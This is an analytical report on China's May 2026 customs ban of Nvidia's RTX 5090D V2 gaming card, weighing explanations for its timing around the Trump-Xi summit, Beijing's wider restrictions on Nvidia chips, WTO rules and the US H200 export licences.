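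These tests do not include the full RTX 5090, so the V2 can only be compared with it indirectly. TrendForce, citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, reports no difference in gaming performance between the RTX 5090 and the first RTX 5090D, so the V2 should be within about 2% of the RTX 5090 in most games. The gap is bigger for AI, because the V2 has 25% less bandwidth and 29% less AI speed than the RTX 5090. It should be at most about 29% slower with any model that fits in its memory.

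Asia Times cites media reports that the RTX 5090 is 30% to 68% faster than the RTX 5080. If these figures are for games, the V2 would be roughly 27% to 65% faster than the RTX 5080, the best Nvidia gaming card that Chinese buyers could still import after the ban. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly plans new RTX 5090 DD variant for China*, which uses an early name for the V2, gives the RTX 5080's bandwidth as 960 gigabytes a second. The V2 could therefore generate text up to 40% faster with a small model that fits on either card. For many AI developers, the V2's extra 8 gigabytes of memory would matter more than its speed.

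### How many of the cards went to AI

Nobody has published a count of how many of these cards are used for AI. When the V2 came out, Tom's Hardware called AI "the primary use case scenario for these graphics cards in China", but gave no figures. The Next Web and the Kdnet columnist write about AI buyers in general terms, and other commentators in Asia Times mention hobbyists who run open models at home. Peddie thinks developers of large models were never the intended customers. These accounts could all be true, because a card that is useless for training a leading model may still sell well to small companies, universities and enthusiasts.

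In September 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that a gaming card on China's grey market cost half as much as the RTX Pro 6000D and by some measures beat it at inference. So a company that wanted to run models had a good reason to consider gaming cards, even if it could get a workstation card. This is only indirect evidence that companies bought them for AI. It doesn't show how many did, and it concerns a different card from the V2.

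Nvidia's revenue figures do not distinguish cards bought for games from cards that ended up running language models. The company includes gaming in a segment it calls Edge Computing.

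## The Beijing summit and the explanations for the timing

Chinese customs acted against the card on 15 May 2026, the last day of Donald Trump's state visit. No source documents Beijing's motive for the ban or its timing, so the explanations are inferences from what the two sides said and did about chips around that week. The card's usefulness for AI gave Beijing a reason to keep it out of China, but that reason had existed since the card went on sale in August 2025 and does not explain the date of the ban.

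### How Huang joined the visit

The White House's first list of business leaders for the trip had 16 names, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the summit. Tim Cook of Apple and Elon Musk of Tesla were on it, but Jensen Huang was not. (Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, but he was back in charge by 4 December, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman reported in *No Red Flags* (2026).)

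People familiar with the conversations told Semafor that Huang and Trump had discussed how Huang's presence might bring the trip unwanted scrutiny. Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China had angered Republicans who wanted a harder line, and one of Semafor's sources said Huang could avoid "awkward conversations" by staying home. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, took Huang's absence as a sign that American chip companies had little to discuss with the Chinese government.

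The press then reported that Huang was not going. On the morning of Tuesday 12 May Trump saw the reports, phoned Huang and asked him to come, according to Semafor's source. Huang flew to Anchorage and boarded Air Force One while it refuelled there. Trump called the reports of a snub "incorrect", Feng and Ji wrote in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang joins Trump's trip to China at last minute* (2026). A White House spokesman said only that Huang's schedule had changed, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026). But unnamed people at Nvidia told the Chinese financial news outlet Caixin that the trip had been arranged two days earlier.

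On either account, Huang's place was settled only a few days before customs listed the card. Officials would have had little time to prepare if they wanted to embarrass him personally, but much longer if their target was the American visit as a whole.

Investors hoped the talks would open the Chinese market to the H200. Nvidia's shares rose about 2% on 13 May to a record $227.16, which valued the company at about $5.4 trillion, as Roshan reported in *Nvidia stock hits new ATH again* (2026). John Vinh, an analyst at the investment bank KeyBanc, thought Chinese companies would buy around 1.5 million H200s for roughly $30 billion, according to the website Sarkari Forms. Another KeyBanc note put the possible revenue at just over $14 billion, according to the investor site Stocktwits. The US licences may account for the difference, because they reportedly allowed about ten buyers up to 75,000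 chips each. That is 750,000 in total, half of Vinh's figure.

### What officials said about chips

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer gave the clearest American account. "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting," he told Bloomberg TV, adding that China would decide whether to let in the H200. Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026) has a timestamp equivalent to 8:13 a.m. on 15 May in Beijing, so Greer spoke on the day of the listing, quite possibly before it. According to Taipei Times (2026), he also said that 15 to 17 American chief executives had raised their own companies' concerns at Thursday's meeting between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping.

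Trump was less consistent. As he left for Washington on Friday, he first said the issue had not come up, then that the H200 "did come up, and I think something could happen on that". Hunnicutt (2026) reported that he also said China had not approved purchases of the chip because it wanted to develop its own chips.

Greer's statement and Trump's second one can both be true. Greer was talking about US export controls and about one meeting. Trump was talking about Chinese purchases of a chip that Washington had already agreed to license, and the two sides could have discussed those purchases at another point in the visit. This fits Huang's account, reported in the Miami Herald's *China will open its market to AI chips from US*, that he had not raised H200 sales with Chinese officials himself but that the subject had come up between the two governments.

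Fudan University objects to the American emphasis on China's choice, arguing that US conditions partly caused the Chinese reluctance that US officials blamed for the deadlock. US rules require Nvidia to give up a share of the revenue and to route the chips through the United States for testing, which has raised fears in China of tampering and hidden access. The argument is fair for the H200, but it does not apply to the RTX 5090D V2, which needed no US licence.

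Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke mainly about AI safety. He told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful AI models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. He said the United States could hold such talks because it was ahead. After the summit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged that Trump had allowed sales of certain chips, but said it would be "dumb" to sell China technology that it could copy and use to overtake the United States.

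Neither country's official summary of the meeting explicitly mentions their competition over AI and chips, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. China announced a dialogue between the governments on AI, but the United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS published its analysis. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry said that the two leaders had held "constructive exchanges on AI" and agreed to start the dialogue. The Financial Times reported the ban the same day.

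On 18 May, three days after the listing, Huang told Bloomberg Television that the Chinese government had to decide how much of its market to protect. "My sense is that over time the market will open," he said. He was talking about AI chips in general and gave no sign of knowing about the ban on the gaming card.

### A signal to Washington

Jowi Morales of Tom's Hardware suggests that the ban, together with the restrictions on the H200, may have been a signal that China does not need weakened American chips. *China shuts the door on Nvidia* (2026), by the broker XTB, instead describes the ban as one of Beijing's clearest signals in months that China's technology sector should rely more on domestic products. Beijing would have meant that message at least as much for Chinese companies as for Washington.

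A related theory concerns national pride. A card manufacturer quoted by the Hong Kong hardware site HKEPC thought the government probably found the card insulting because it was downgraded. Peddie reports similar speculation among industry analysts, who point out that Chinese customers were paying a flagship price for a second-tier card. But the card was just as downgraded in August 2025, when Beijing let it go on sale. Pride also cannot explain why Beijing held back the H200, a full-strength chip.

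If Beijing had meant the ban as a signal to the American delegation, one would expect an announcement, a pointed remark from a Chinese official, or a private word before the delegation left. None of these is on record. The news came out through a hardware site and a newspaper, not from the Chinese government, and according to HKEPC the ban took Nvidia by surprise. The foreign ministry's friendly tone on 19 May is also hard to reconcile with a public rebuke.

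Beijing could still have told Washington privately or counted on a leak. Customs had notified card makers and logistics companies, so the news was likely to get out. Somebody also gave the Financial Times access to a document. That could equally have been an official who wanted the ban known or a trader whose cards were stuck at the border.

### A bargaining position

Beijing might have imposed the ban to have something to trade away later, though few of the analysts who wrote about the card openly argue this. A former Taiwanese legislator used the phrase "bargaining chip" in Semafor, but to describe Huang's usefulness to Trump.

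The two countries still had issues to negotiate. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute notes that the summit did not appear to reaffirm an October 2025 pledge against major escalation. The pledge covered US controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and Chinese controls on rare earths, which many electronic products need. Greer said only that both sides were willing to extend the one-year trade truce, and the two presidents planned to meet again in September. China also objected to the H200 licence terms.

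But bargaining normally involves a demand, and nobody has reported one in connection with the card. If Greer is right, the leaders did not discuss the US controls that China would most obviously want to change. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) argues that easing those controls is no longer a top priority for Beijing. The controls push Chinese companies towards Chinese chips, and officials can tolerate them unless Washington suddenly makes them much tighter. If so, Beijing has less reason to make concessions to get them eased.

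The card would also have given Beijing little leverage. The Next Web estimates that it brought in a low-single-digit percentage of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, so Washington would have gained little if Beijing had lifted the ban. In September, Beijing signaled that it might allow the RTX Pro 5500. That could be read as a concession, but there is no public evidence that Beijing got anything in exchange, and the signal did not cover the banned card.

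### Closing a gap in an existing policy

The Financial Times' own explanation is that China wants American chips, especially the reduced versions, out of its market. In that case, the ban would extend the restrictions on the H20, the H200 and the RTX Pro 6000D. The gaming card was still available, and the Kdnet columnist quoted by Asia Times called it a "back channel" to the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Next Web also treats the ban as part of the wider instructions on buying Nvidia processors.

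If this explanation is correct, AI developers were using the card, Beijing had treated similar products the same way, and it would allow less useful cards to stay on sale. The evidence supports all three points. According to Zakomoldina's summary of the Financial Times article, AI developers and research laboratories used the card to train small language models as well as to run finished ones. Beijing left the RTX 5080, which has less memory, on the market.

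Mujtaba also cites reports that AI firms were getting around the card's main weakness, its limited memory, by rebuilding it with 48 gigabytes, twice the original amount. One rebuilt card could hold the 70-billion-parameter model that would otherwise need two cards. Mujtaba adds that JD.com, China's largest retail platform, had a page for "AI GPUs" that offered the card alongside several banned Nvidia products, until press coverage led to the page's removal. Such open marketing would have been hard for regulators to miss and might explain why they acted in the spring of 2026 rather than the previous autumn, though no source makes that connection.

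Several analysts explain why Beijing would accept the drawbacks of such a policy, though they are writing about data-centre chips rather than this card. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) compares such a policy with China's treatment of Visa and Mastercard, which Beijing kept out of domestic payments for years, putting up with worse service while its own network, UnionPay, caught up. It also argues that Chinese officials no longer trust American supply after Washington's reversals on the H20. Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS adds in the DigiChina collection that buying Nvidia's chips means depending on Taiwan, where they are made and which China claims as its territory.

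Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes a dispute inside the Chinese government. Security officials want American chips to be a stopgap at most, while others want companies to have the computing power they need for AI. She was discussing the H200, but her account is also consistent with an agency banning the gaming card before Beijing had settled its policy on every Nvidia product.

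Peddie calls the ban "strategically incoherent" because Nvidia had already limited the card's AI speed. The manufacturer quoted by HKEPC agrees that banning it would not help Chinese AI chips. Both underrate the card's use for AI. A developer who can no longer get one has a little more reason to try a Chinese chip. The objection is much stronger for gamers, most of whom will presumably buy an RTX 5080 instead. Asia Times reports that the RTX 5080 is several times faster than the best Chinese graphics card.

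The signal on the RTX Pro 5500 is harder to explain if Beijing wanted to close every route to Blackwell. That card uses the same Blackwell design and has far more memory, yet Beijing was considering allowing it only four months later. Perhaps Beijing wanted to control who bought the chips. A ministry can ask large companies how many workstation cards they want and limit the number, but it cannot easily do that with gaming cards that shops sell to anyone. Beijing may also have changed its mind.

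A gap in the policy explains why officials chose this card much better than it explains why they chose that Friday.

### A coincidence of dates

The date may have had nothing to do with the visit. A customs office could have been working through a list of Nvidia products and reached this one on 15 May. The lack of an announcement is consistent with this explanation, though none of the analysts named above argues for it at any length.

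The card had been on sale for nine months, or about 190 working days, and the visit took up three of them. If customs was equally likely to act on any working day, the chance that it would act during the visit was roughly 1 in 60. This figure overstates the case against coincidence, because commentators would also have found meaning in other dates, such as the release of Nvidia's quarterly results on 20 May, a new US licence or a round of trade talks. If there were a dozen such three-day periods in the nine months, the chance that customs would act during one of them was about 1 in 5.

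Customs was reportedly already stopping Nvidia's H200 in January, so it did not need a summit to act against the company. Better evidence that the timing was a coincidence would be that customs added a batch of unrelated goods to the list on the same day, or that officials drafted the order before they knew the dates of the visit. Nobody has published either detail.

The summit could also have determined the date without the ban being meant as a message. Chinese officials might have waited to see whether the Americans would offer something on chips, then gone ahead when Thursday's meeting produced nothing. Or they might have delayed the ban until their guests were leaving, to avoid a confrontation. Nagaland Post's *China Bans Nvidia Gaming Chip Hours After Trump's Visit* would support the second explanation if its headline were reliable, but the underlying evidence gives only the day, not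 the hour. Either explanation would fit a policy of closing gaps and make the date less of a coincidence. Both remain guesses until someone discloses when officials made the decision.

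## How China restricts purchases of Nvidia chips

By the time customs listed the RTX 5090D V2, Chinese authorities had spent about ten months steering companies away from Nvidia's chips, mostly without announcing it. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), a database entry on the RTX Pro 6000D, links to five related measures on chips and chipmaking equipment between August 2025 and May 2026. The descriptions of all six measures include the word "reportedly" because outsiders know of them only through the press. The government did publicise two other actions, both against Nvidia itself rather than its customers.

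| When | Who acted | On whom | What they did | How companies learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From December 2024 | State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) | Nvidia | Antitrust investigation | Public statements |
| July 2025 | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Nvidia | Summons over the H20 | Notice on the CAC's website |
| Summer 2025 | Unnamed authorities | A range of companies | Advice against using the H20 | Private notices |
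| September 2025 | CAC | Large technology companies | Order to stop testing and buying the RTX Pro 6000D | Private instructions |
| Autumn 2025 | Customs, with the CAC | Chip importers | Stricter inspections at major ports | Checks on their shipments |
| Autumn 2025 | Unnamed regulators | New data centres with state funding | Order to use only Chinese AI chips | Private guidance |
| January 2026 | Customs and other officials | Customs agents and technology companies | Block on the H200 | Word from customs, and meetings |
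| From January 2026 | National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and two ministries | Companies that want H200s | Approval of individual purchases | Answers to their requests |
| May 2026 | Customs | Anyone importing the RTX 5090D V2 | Listing as a banned import | Word from customs to card makers and shippers |

### The two public cases against Nvidia

SAMR, China's market regulator, is investigating Nvidia's $6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox Technologies, a maker of networking equipment that connects chips in data centres. SAMR approved the deal in 2020 on condition that Nvidia kept competition fair in the markets for data transmission and networking equipment, according to JURIST's *China finds Nvidia violated antimonopoly law in preliminary probe* (2025). Nvidia also had to keep supplying Chinese customers with GPUs and Mellanox products on fair terms. In 2022, US export controls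 began to forbid some of those sales.

The investigation opened on 9 December 2024, a week after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory. On 15 September 2025, during a week of trade talks between the two countries, SAMR announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions, as Chan reported in *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says* (2025). SAMR did not say which ones.

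The maximum fine is 10% of the previous year's revenue, according to Caixin Global's *China escalates antitrust scrutiny of Nvidia over Mellanox deal* (2025). Nvidia's sales in China were about $17 billion in the financial year to January 2025, which would make the maximum about $1.7 billion. If SAMR counted worldwide sales, it would be about $13 billion. On 1 November 2025, after Trump and Xi had agreed on a trade truce, the White House announced that China would end its investigations of US chip companies, including antitrust cases. SAMR does not appear to have fined Nvidia or formally closed the case. The case does not stop Chinese companies from buying chips, so it is better understood as pressure on Nvidia and Washington.

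The CAC's summons had a more direct effect on buyers. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, the CAC called the company in to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip and hand over documents, according to Fortune (2025). A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a device or control it. TRT World (2025) reported that the CAC pointed to US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and claimed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control.

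Under Chinese law, officials who find a serious security risk can summon a company's representatives and require them to fix it. A summons is not normally a penalty, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The likely fine for a company was at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), which is trivial for Nvidia.

The bigger threat was a formal cybersecurity review. Any of 13 ministries and agencies can start one, with the approval of a Communist Party commission, if it believes a product may affect national security. The Cyberspace Administration of China opened such a review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, on 31 March 2023, and announced on 21 May that the company had failed it. Operators of critical infrastructure, mainly government bodies and state-owned companies, then had to stop buying Micron's products, and many other companies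 became cautious about buying them.

No formal review of Nvidia appears to have followed the summons. But a company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on H20s now had to consider that it might later have to remove them.

### Instructions to Chinese buyers

Over the same few weeks, Chinese authorities sent notices to various companies discouraging them from using the H20, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The notices advised most strongly against using the chip for government or national-security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. Reuters later described the result as a de facto block on H20 sales from around August.

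The September order on the RTX Pro 6000D was firmer. The CAC told companies to stop testing the card and cancel existing orders, according to Bloomberg. Several companies had already begun testing it with Nvidia's server suppliers. Companies have to check that a new card works with their servers and software before they install thousands of them, so buyers would still have that work to do if the CAC reversed the order.

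Reports disagree on which Nvidia chips the order covered. The Financial Times first reported that it covered all of Nvidia's AI chips, then removed the word "all", according to a correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). In October the Financial Times again reported that the CAC had told companies to end orders and testing for all Nvidia products. The evidence is strongest for the RTX Pro 6000D, the only card Bloomberg's own sources named. If the order was wider, it cannot have had much effect on the RTX 5090D V2, which stayed on sale for another eight months.

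Neither Bloomberg nor the Financial Times mentioned a penalty for disobeying. The CAC had little need for one with companies like ByteDance and Alibaba, because it regulates their apps, their use of data and the AI models they offer to the public.

Two sources told Reuters that regulators had separately ordered new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. One private company in north-western China put a planned data centre with Nvidia chips on hold before construction began.

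The sources did not identify the regulators or know whether the order applied nationwide. The order could affect much of the market, since most Chinese data centres have received some state money. Reuters found in government tenders that AI data centres had drawn more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021. A private company that has accepted a local subsidy may therefore no longer be free to choose its chips.

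### Approval of individual purchases

In January 2026 officials told some technology companies that they would approve purchases of the H200 only in special circumstances, such as research with universities. Unlike the September order, this policy let companies ask for an exception.

Several government bodies share the decision. Later in January, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the commerce ministry approved purchases by four companies while the NDRC, China's economic planning agency, was still deciding the conditions, according to DQ India's *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia H200 chips*. The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200* reported that one of Reuters' sources said the terms were too restrictive and customers were not yet placing orders. By July, applicants had to state how many chips they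 needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

Reports from August name the NDRC as the body that decides on each purchase. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* attributes this to the Financial Times. In September, however, MIIT asked companies about their plans for the RTX Pro 5500. Most likely, MIIT collects requests and advises on what the industry needs, and the NDRC makes the final decision. No published procedure confirms this, and there is no known deadline for an answer or right of appeal.

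### From inspections to import bans

Until autumn 2025, Chinese customs did little to stop chip imports as long as the importer paid the duties. After the CAC's September order, teams of officers began strict checks on chip shipments at major ports in coordination with the CAC, according to the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*. They looked for the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D to make sure Chinese companies had stopped ordering them.

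One source told the newspaper that the checks later covered all advanced chips, partly to catch smuggled ones. The Financial Times had earlier reported that smugglers brought at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's top AI chips into China in three months of 2025. US law banned those exports, so Chinese officers carrying out their own government's policy were also helping to enforce American controls. Some officials also checked old import declarations for false statements. As part of the same campaign, they investigated Tower Research, an American trading firm, over alleged smuggling of hardware that included advanced chips.

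In January 2026 customs authorities went beyond inspections and told customs agents, the firms that handle import paperwork, that the H200 was not permitted to enter China. The same week, officials also called in technology companies and told them not to buy the chip unless necessary. One source told Reuters that the officials spoke so harshly that their instructions amounted to a ban for the time being (Reuters report, published in The Standard as *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*). The officials gave no reasons and did not say whether the measure was temporary.

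With the May listing, customs used the same method as in January, privately telling the trade that a chip could not come in, but this time the product was a gaming chip. H200 buyers were mostly large companies that had also heard from officials directly, whereas no instruction to buyers is known to have accompanied the ban on the RTX 5090D V2. Card makers and shippers seem to have been the first to hear of it. Tech4Gamers' *China Reportedly Blocks Entry of Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2 Graphics Cards* pointed out that Beijing was stopping the card, since readers could easily have assumed it was Washington after the trouble over the card's predecessor.

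### What changes at the border

An instruction to ByteDance or Alibaba works because both companies are large, known to the regulator and dependent on its goodwill. Officials can phone them to follow up, ask for purchase records and make exceptions. They cannot do this with the thousands of small companies, university groups and individuals who buy graphics cards from shops and online sellers. A small company could also buy cards and rent them to a larger one that had promised not to order any.

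An import ban closes these gaps by stopping the product regardless of who is buying it. Customs does not need to know whether a card will run games or language models, and the same card can do both. This makes the ban simpler to apply but much less precise. It affected the home hobbyists whom Asia Times mentions as well as AI companies. Unlike a large company, a student who wants one graphics card has no way to explain to the NDRC why a foreign chip is needed.

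Customs codes describe broad types of goods and do not distinguish the banned RTX 5090D V2 from the RTX 5080, which is still allowed. Customs officers therefore need a list of model names to check against labels and invoices. An importer could try to evade the ban by declaring the banned card as the permitted one, so the earlier search for false declarations is also relevant here.

Unlike an instruction to buyers, a border ban also does not affect cards already in the country and cannot make a company remove chips from a half-built data centre. The two methods work best together, as in January, but China had to rely almost entirely on customs to block the gaming card.

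### Published catalogues and an unpublished list

Chinese law provides a public procedure for banning imports. Under the Foreign Trade Law, the commerce ministry and other departments publish catalogues of goods whose import they prohibit or restrict. The grounds include protecting national security, public health and the environment. The government may also restrict imports to help establish a particular domestic industry. The catalogues of prohibited goods include rhinoceros horn, tiger bone and many kinds of used electrical equipment.

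State Council regulations require the ministry to publish a catalogue of restricted goods at least 21 days before it takes effect or, in an emergency, no later than the day it takes effect. An importer can look up the customs code before paying for a shipment.

The law also lets the commerce ministry act faster, with the State Council's approval, by temporarily banning or restricting a particular product that is not in any catalogue. The listing of the RTX 5090D V2 might be based on such a decision or only on an internal instruction to customs, and nobody outside the government has shown which.

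Without a published text, an importer may learn of the ban only when its cards are already at the port. It cannot check whether the ban covers bare chips as well as finished cards, or when the ban will end. Chinese law lets companies ask for a review of a customs decision or sue over it, but that is difficult without a written decision. A shipping company that needs customs to clear its other goods every week also has good reason not to challenge a decision.

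An unpublished list gives the government flexibility. Officials can add a product without explaining why, exempt one importer, or remove the product without appearing to back down. Other countries also have no document to complain about. The secrecy may help explain why Colorful, a manufacturer of the card, could deny in June that any ban existed.

### World Trade Organization rules

Banning imports of one company's graphics card appears to breach the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which China joined in 2001. Article XI of the WTO's main agreement on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), forbids members to ban or restrict imports except through duties, taxes or other charges. The prohibition covers quotas, import licences and "other measures", so it would apply to refused permits as well as a formal list.

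An old case about computer chips suggests that unofficial pressure can also count as a trade restriction. In the 1980s the Japanese government used "administrative guidance", which was not legally binding, to stop its chipmakers from exporting below cost. A GATT panel ruled in 1988 that this restricted exports, because companies had strong reasons to comply and the system depended on the government's involvement. The CAC's instructions to buyers are similar in both respects. A complaint about them might instead use Article III, which requires a country to treat imported goods no less favourably than its own once they are inside its borders.

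The order to data centres may conflict with the WTO's ban on subsidies that a company receives only if it uses domestic goods instead of imported ones. Goods that a government buys for its own use are exempt, but it would be hard to apply that exemption to a private company's commercial data centre.

WTO members also have to publish general rules on imports promptly, and under Article X they cannot enforce a new import restriction before officially publishing it. When China joined, it made a stricter promise to enforce only trade measures that it had published and made readily available. China would probably fail if it argued that a ban on one company's product is not a general rule. In a 1996 case about US limits on underwear from Costa Rica, a WTO panel found that a restriction was general if it affected an unidentified number of companies, and anyone might import a graphics card.

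China's best defence would be the security exception in Article XXI. It lets a member take action that it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, such as war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each country decides for itself whether the exception applies. A panel disagreed in a 2019 dispute between Russia and Ukraine, where it examined whether an emergency existed and found that one did. China would have to show that its chip dispute with the United States was serious enough, and that keeping out a gaming card had some plausible connection with its security.

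No government appears to have brought a WTO complaint over China's restrictions on Nvidia, and Nvidia cannot bring one itself because only governments can use the WTO's dispute system. The United States is the obvious complainant, but it defends its own chip export controls, which China challenged at the WTO in December 2022, as security measures. China could use the same defense against a US complaint. Even if the United States won, China could block the ruling by appealing, because the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019.

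China still uses the WTO dispute system to bring its own complaints. The Shenzhen trade-promotion centre (深圳市商务发展促进中心) reported in its bulletin of 1 June 2026 that China had asked for a WTO panel on India's measures affecting solar and IT products.

### How guaranteed demand is meant to help Chinese chipmakers

A new AI chip is expensive to design, but each additional one is fairly cheap to make, so the cost per chip depends heavily on how many are sold. If a company spends $300 million on a design, the design cost is $10,000 per chip if it sells 30,000 chips, but only $1,000 if it sells 300,000. A chipmaker with guaranteed customers can risk the investment and use the income to pay for its next design. Engineers also find the causes of faulty chips as they make more of them.

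Software may matter even more. Developers know Nvidia's CUDA and have years of programs written for it. Chinese chips already rivalled some of Nvidia's products by late 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today, but their makers struggled to win customers who were used to Nvidia's software. No company wants to switch to Chinese chips first, because it would have to rewrite its programs and discover the chips' faults, and competitors who waited could then benefit from its work. If the government makes all of them switch at once, no company gains by waiting and the software improves for everyone.

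The restrictions raise buyers' costs. If a Chinese chip does 60% as much work as the Nvidia chip it replaces, a company needs five chips instead of three, plus the extra servers and electricity. Its engineers also spend months converting software instead of improving models. Some buyers, such as Alibaba, recover part of the money because they also design AI chips. On the day of the reports about the RTX Pro 6000D, Chinese state media announced a deal for Alibaba's cloud business to supply the telecoms company China Unicom with AI computing power, according to Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China*. Small developers have no chip business that could benefit from the policy.

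Guaranteed demand for Chinese chips helps only if factories can meet it. US controls on chipmaking equipment have limited the output of advanced chips at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. If its factories are already full, an order to buy Chinese chips raises prices and waiting times without adding much supply. Beijing reportedly applied the same policy to chip factories in December 2025, requiring them to use at least 50% Chinese equipment. This guarantees a market for Chinese equipment makers, but it could slow chip production if their equipment is worse.

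Case-by-case approval lets officials adjust for such shortages. They can admit enough Nvidia chips to keep AI companies going while limiting imports so that Chinese chipmakers can still sell everything they produce. Analysts interpreted the July 2026 easing as an attempt to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency (Feng, *Game-changer?*, 2026). The policy is therefore more flexible than a complete ban, at least for companies large enough to get an appointment with the NDRC.

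### Beijing's reasons and the objections

The Chinese government has given security reasons for its action on the H20. Ten days before the CAC summoned Nvidia, China's Ministry of State Security warned on social media that some foreign-made chips might contain deliberate backdoors, and suggested that people in sensitive posts could use Chinese chips and operating systems. In CTILS's *Experts* (2025), Pan Helin, who sits on an MIIT expert committee, called the summons normal international practice.

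The CAC has published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20, and Nvidia denies that there is one. But American proposals to track chips gave the suspicion some basis. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location, and the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring such features. Verifying a chip's location is much less intrusive than shutting it down from abroad, but a Chinese ministry could still reasonably hesitate to run its systems on hardware that a rival government wanted to track.

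This argument is strongest for government offices, the military and critical infrastructure, and the August notices on the H20 were firmest about government work. It does much less to explain a ban on a gaming card used at home. It is also hard to reconcile with approving H200s for private companies, unless officials think they can manage the risk by choosing the buyers. If Nvidia's hardware were dangerous in itself, China should have banned the RTX 5080 too.

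Self-reliance explains more of the measures. Washington's reversals on the H20 had shown that a company depending on the chip could lose its supply at any time. US Treasury Secretary Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick also described the H20 as an outdated chip whose sale could slow Huawei's growth in China. Geopolitechs reported that scepticism about the chip rose sharply in China after these remarks. If American officials wanted to sell the H20 to weaken Huawei, Beijing had a reason not to buy it.

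Senior Chinese officials also concluded in autumn 2025 that domestic chips had become comparable to the less powerful chips Nvidia made for China. The remaining concern was that Chinese firms would lose their customers to a large influx of American chips before becoming competitive.

Critics say the policy harms the AI companies it is meant to make independent. Reuters reported that the data-centre order could widen China's gap with the United States, where Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres with Nvidia's best chips. Nvidia has a commercial interest in making the same argument. In September 2026 a company spokesperson blamed both "outdated US export controls" and "China's own limits on US imports", according to The News International. The harm depends largely on how long the shortage of good Chinese chips lasts, since a secure supply might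 justify a two-year delay but not a permanent lag in AI.

Some analysts suspect that Beijing is using the restrictions to bargain with Washington, a motive it has not stated. When customs blocked the H200 in January, Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group told Reuters that China wanted larger concessions on technology controls before Trump's visit, then planned for April. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought Beijing saw Washington as desperate to sell AI chips and therefore open to pressure, according to DW. Their argument fits the H200, which both governments valued highly, better than it fits the gaming card. It may also explain the secrecy, since officials can trade away an unpublished restriction without repealing anything.

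## US licences for the H200 chip and what came of them

The H200 is a far more powerful AI chip than the banned gaming card. By 11 May 2026, four days before Chinese customs listed the RTX 5090D V2, US officials had approved the sale of more than half a million H200s to Chinese companies, but none had arrived. A limited number entered China that summer and autumn, and in November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them.

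### Trump's decision and the January rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China and that its American rival AMD could sell a comparable chip, the MI325X. The US government would take 25% in return, according to a briefing on the legal news site JD Supra. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the decision followed a meeting with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang. Trump said the sales would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

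The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally changed its policy on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still needed a licence for every sale. BIS had previously reviewed applications under a presumption of denial, meaning that it expected to refuse them. It would now consider each application on its merits if the exporter met a list of conditions.

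The new policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 does about 989 trillion dense operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and the MI325X about 1,307 trillion, so:

H200: 989 × 16 = about 15,800

MI325X: 1,307 × 16 = about 20,900

Officials seem to have set the limit just above the performance of AMD's chip. Both that chip and the H200 are far over the total processing performance (TPP) threshold of 4,800 that Nvidia's gaming cards for China had to stay under. Nvidia's newer data-centre chips still exceed the limit. Blackwell Ultra performs 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 60,000.

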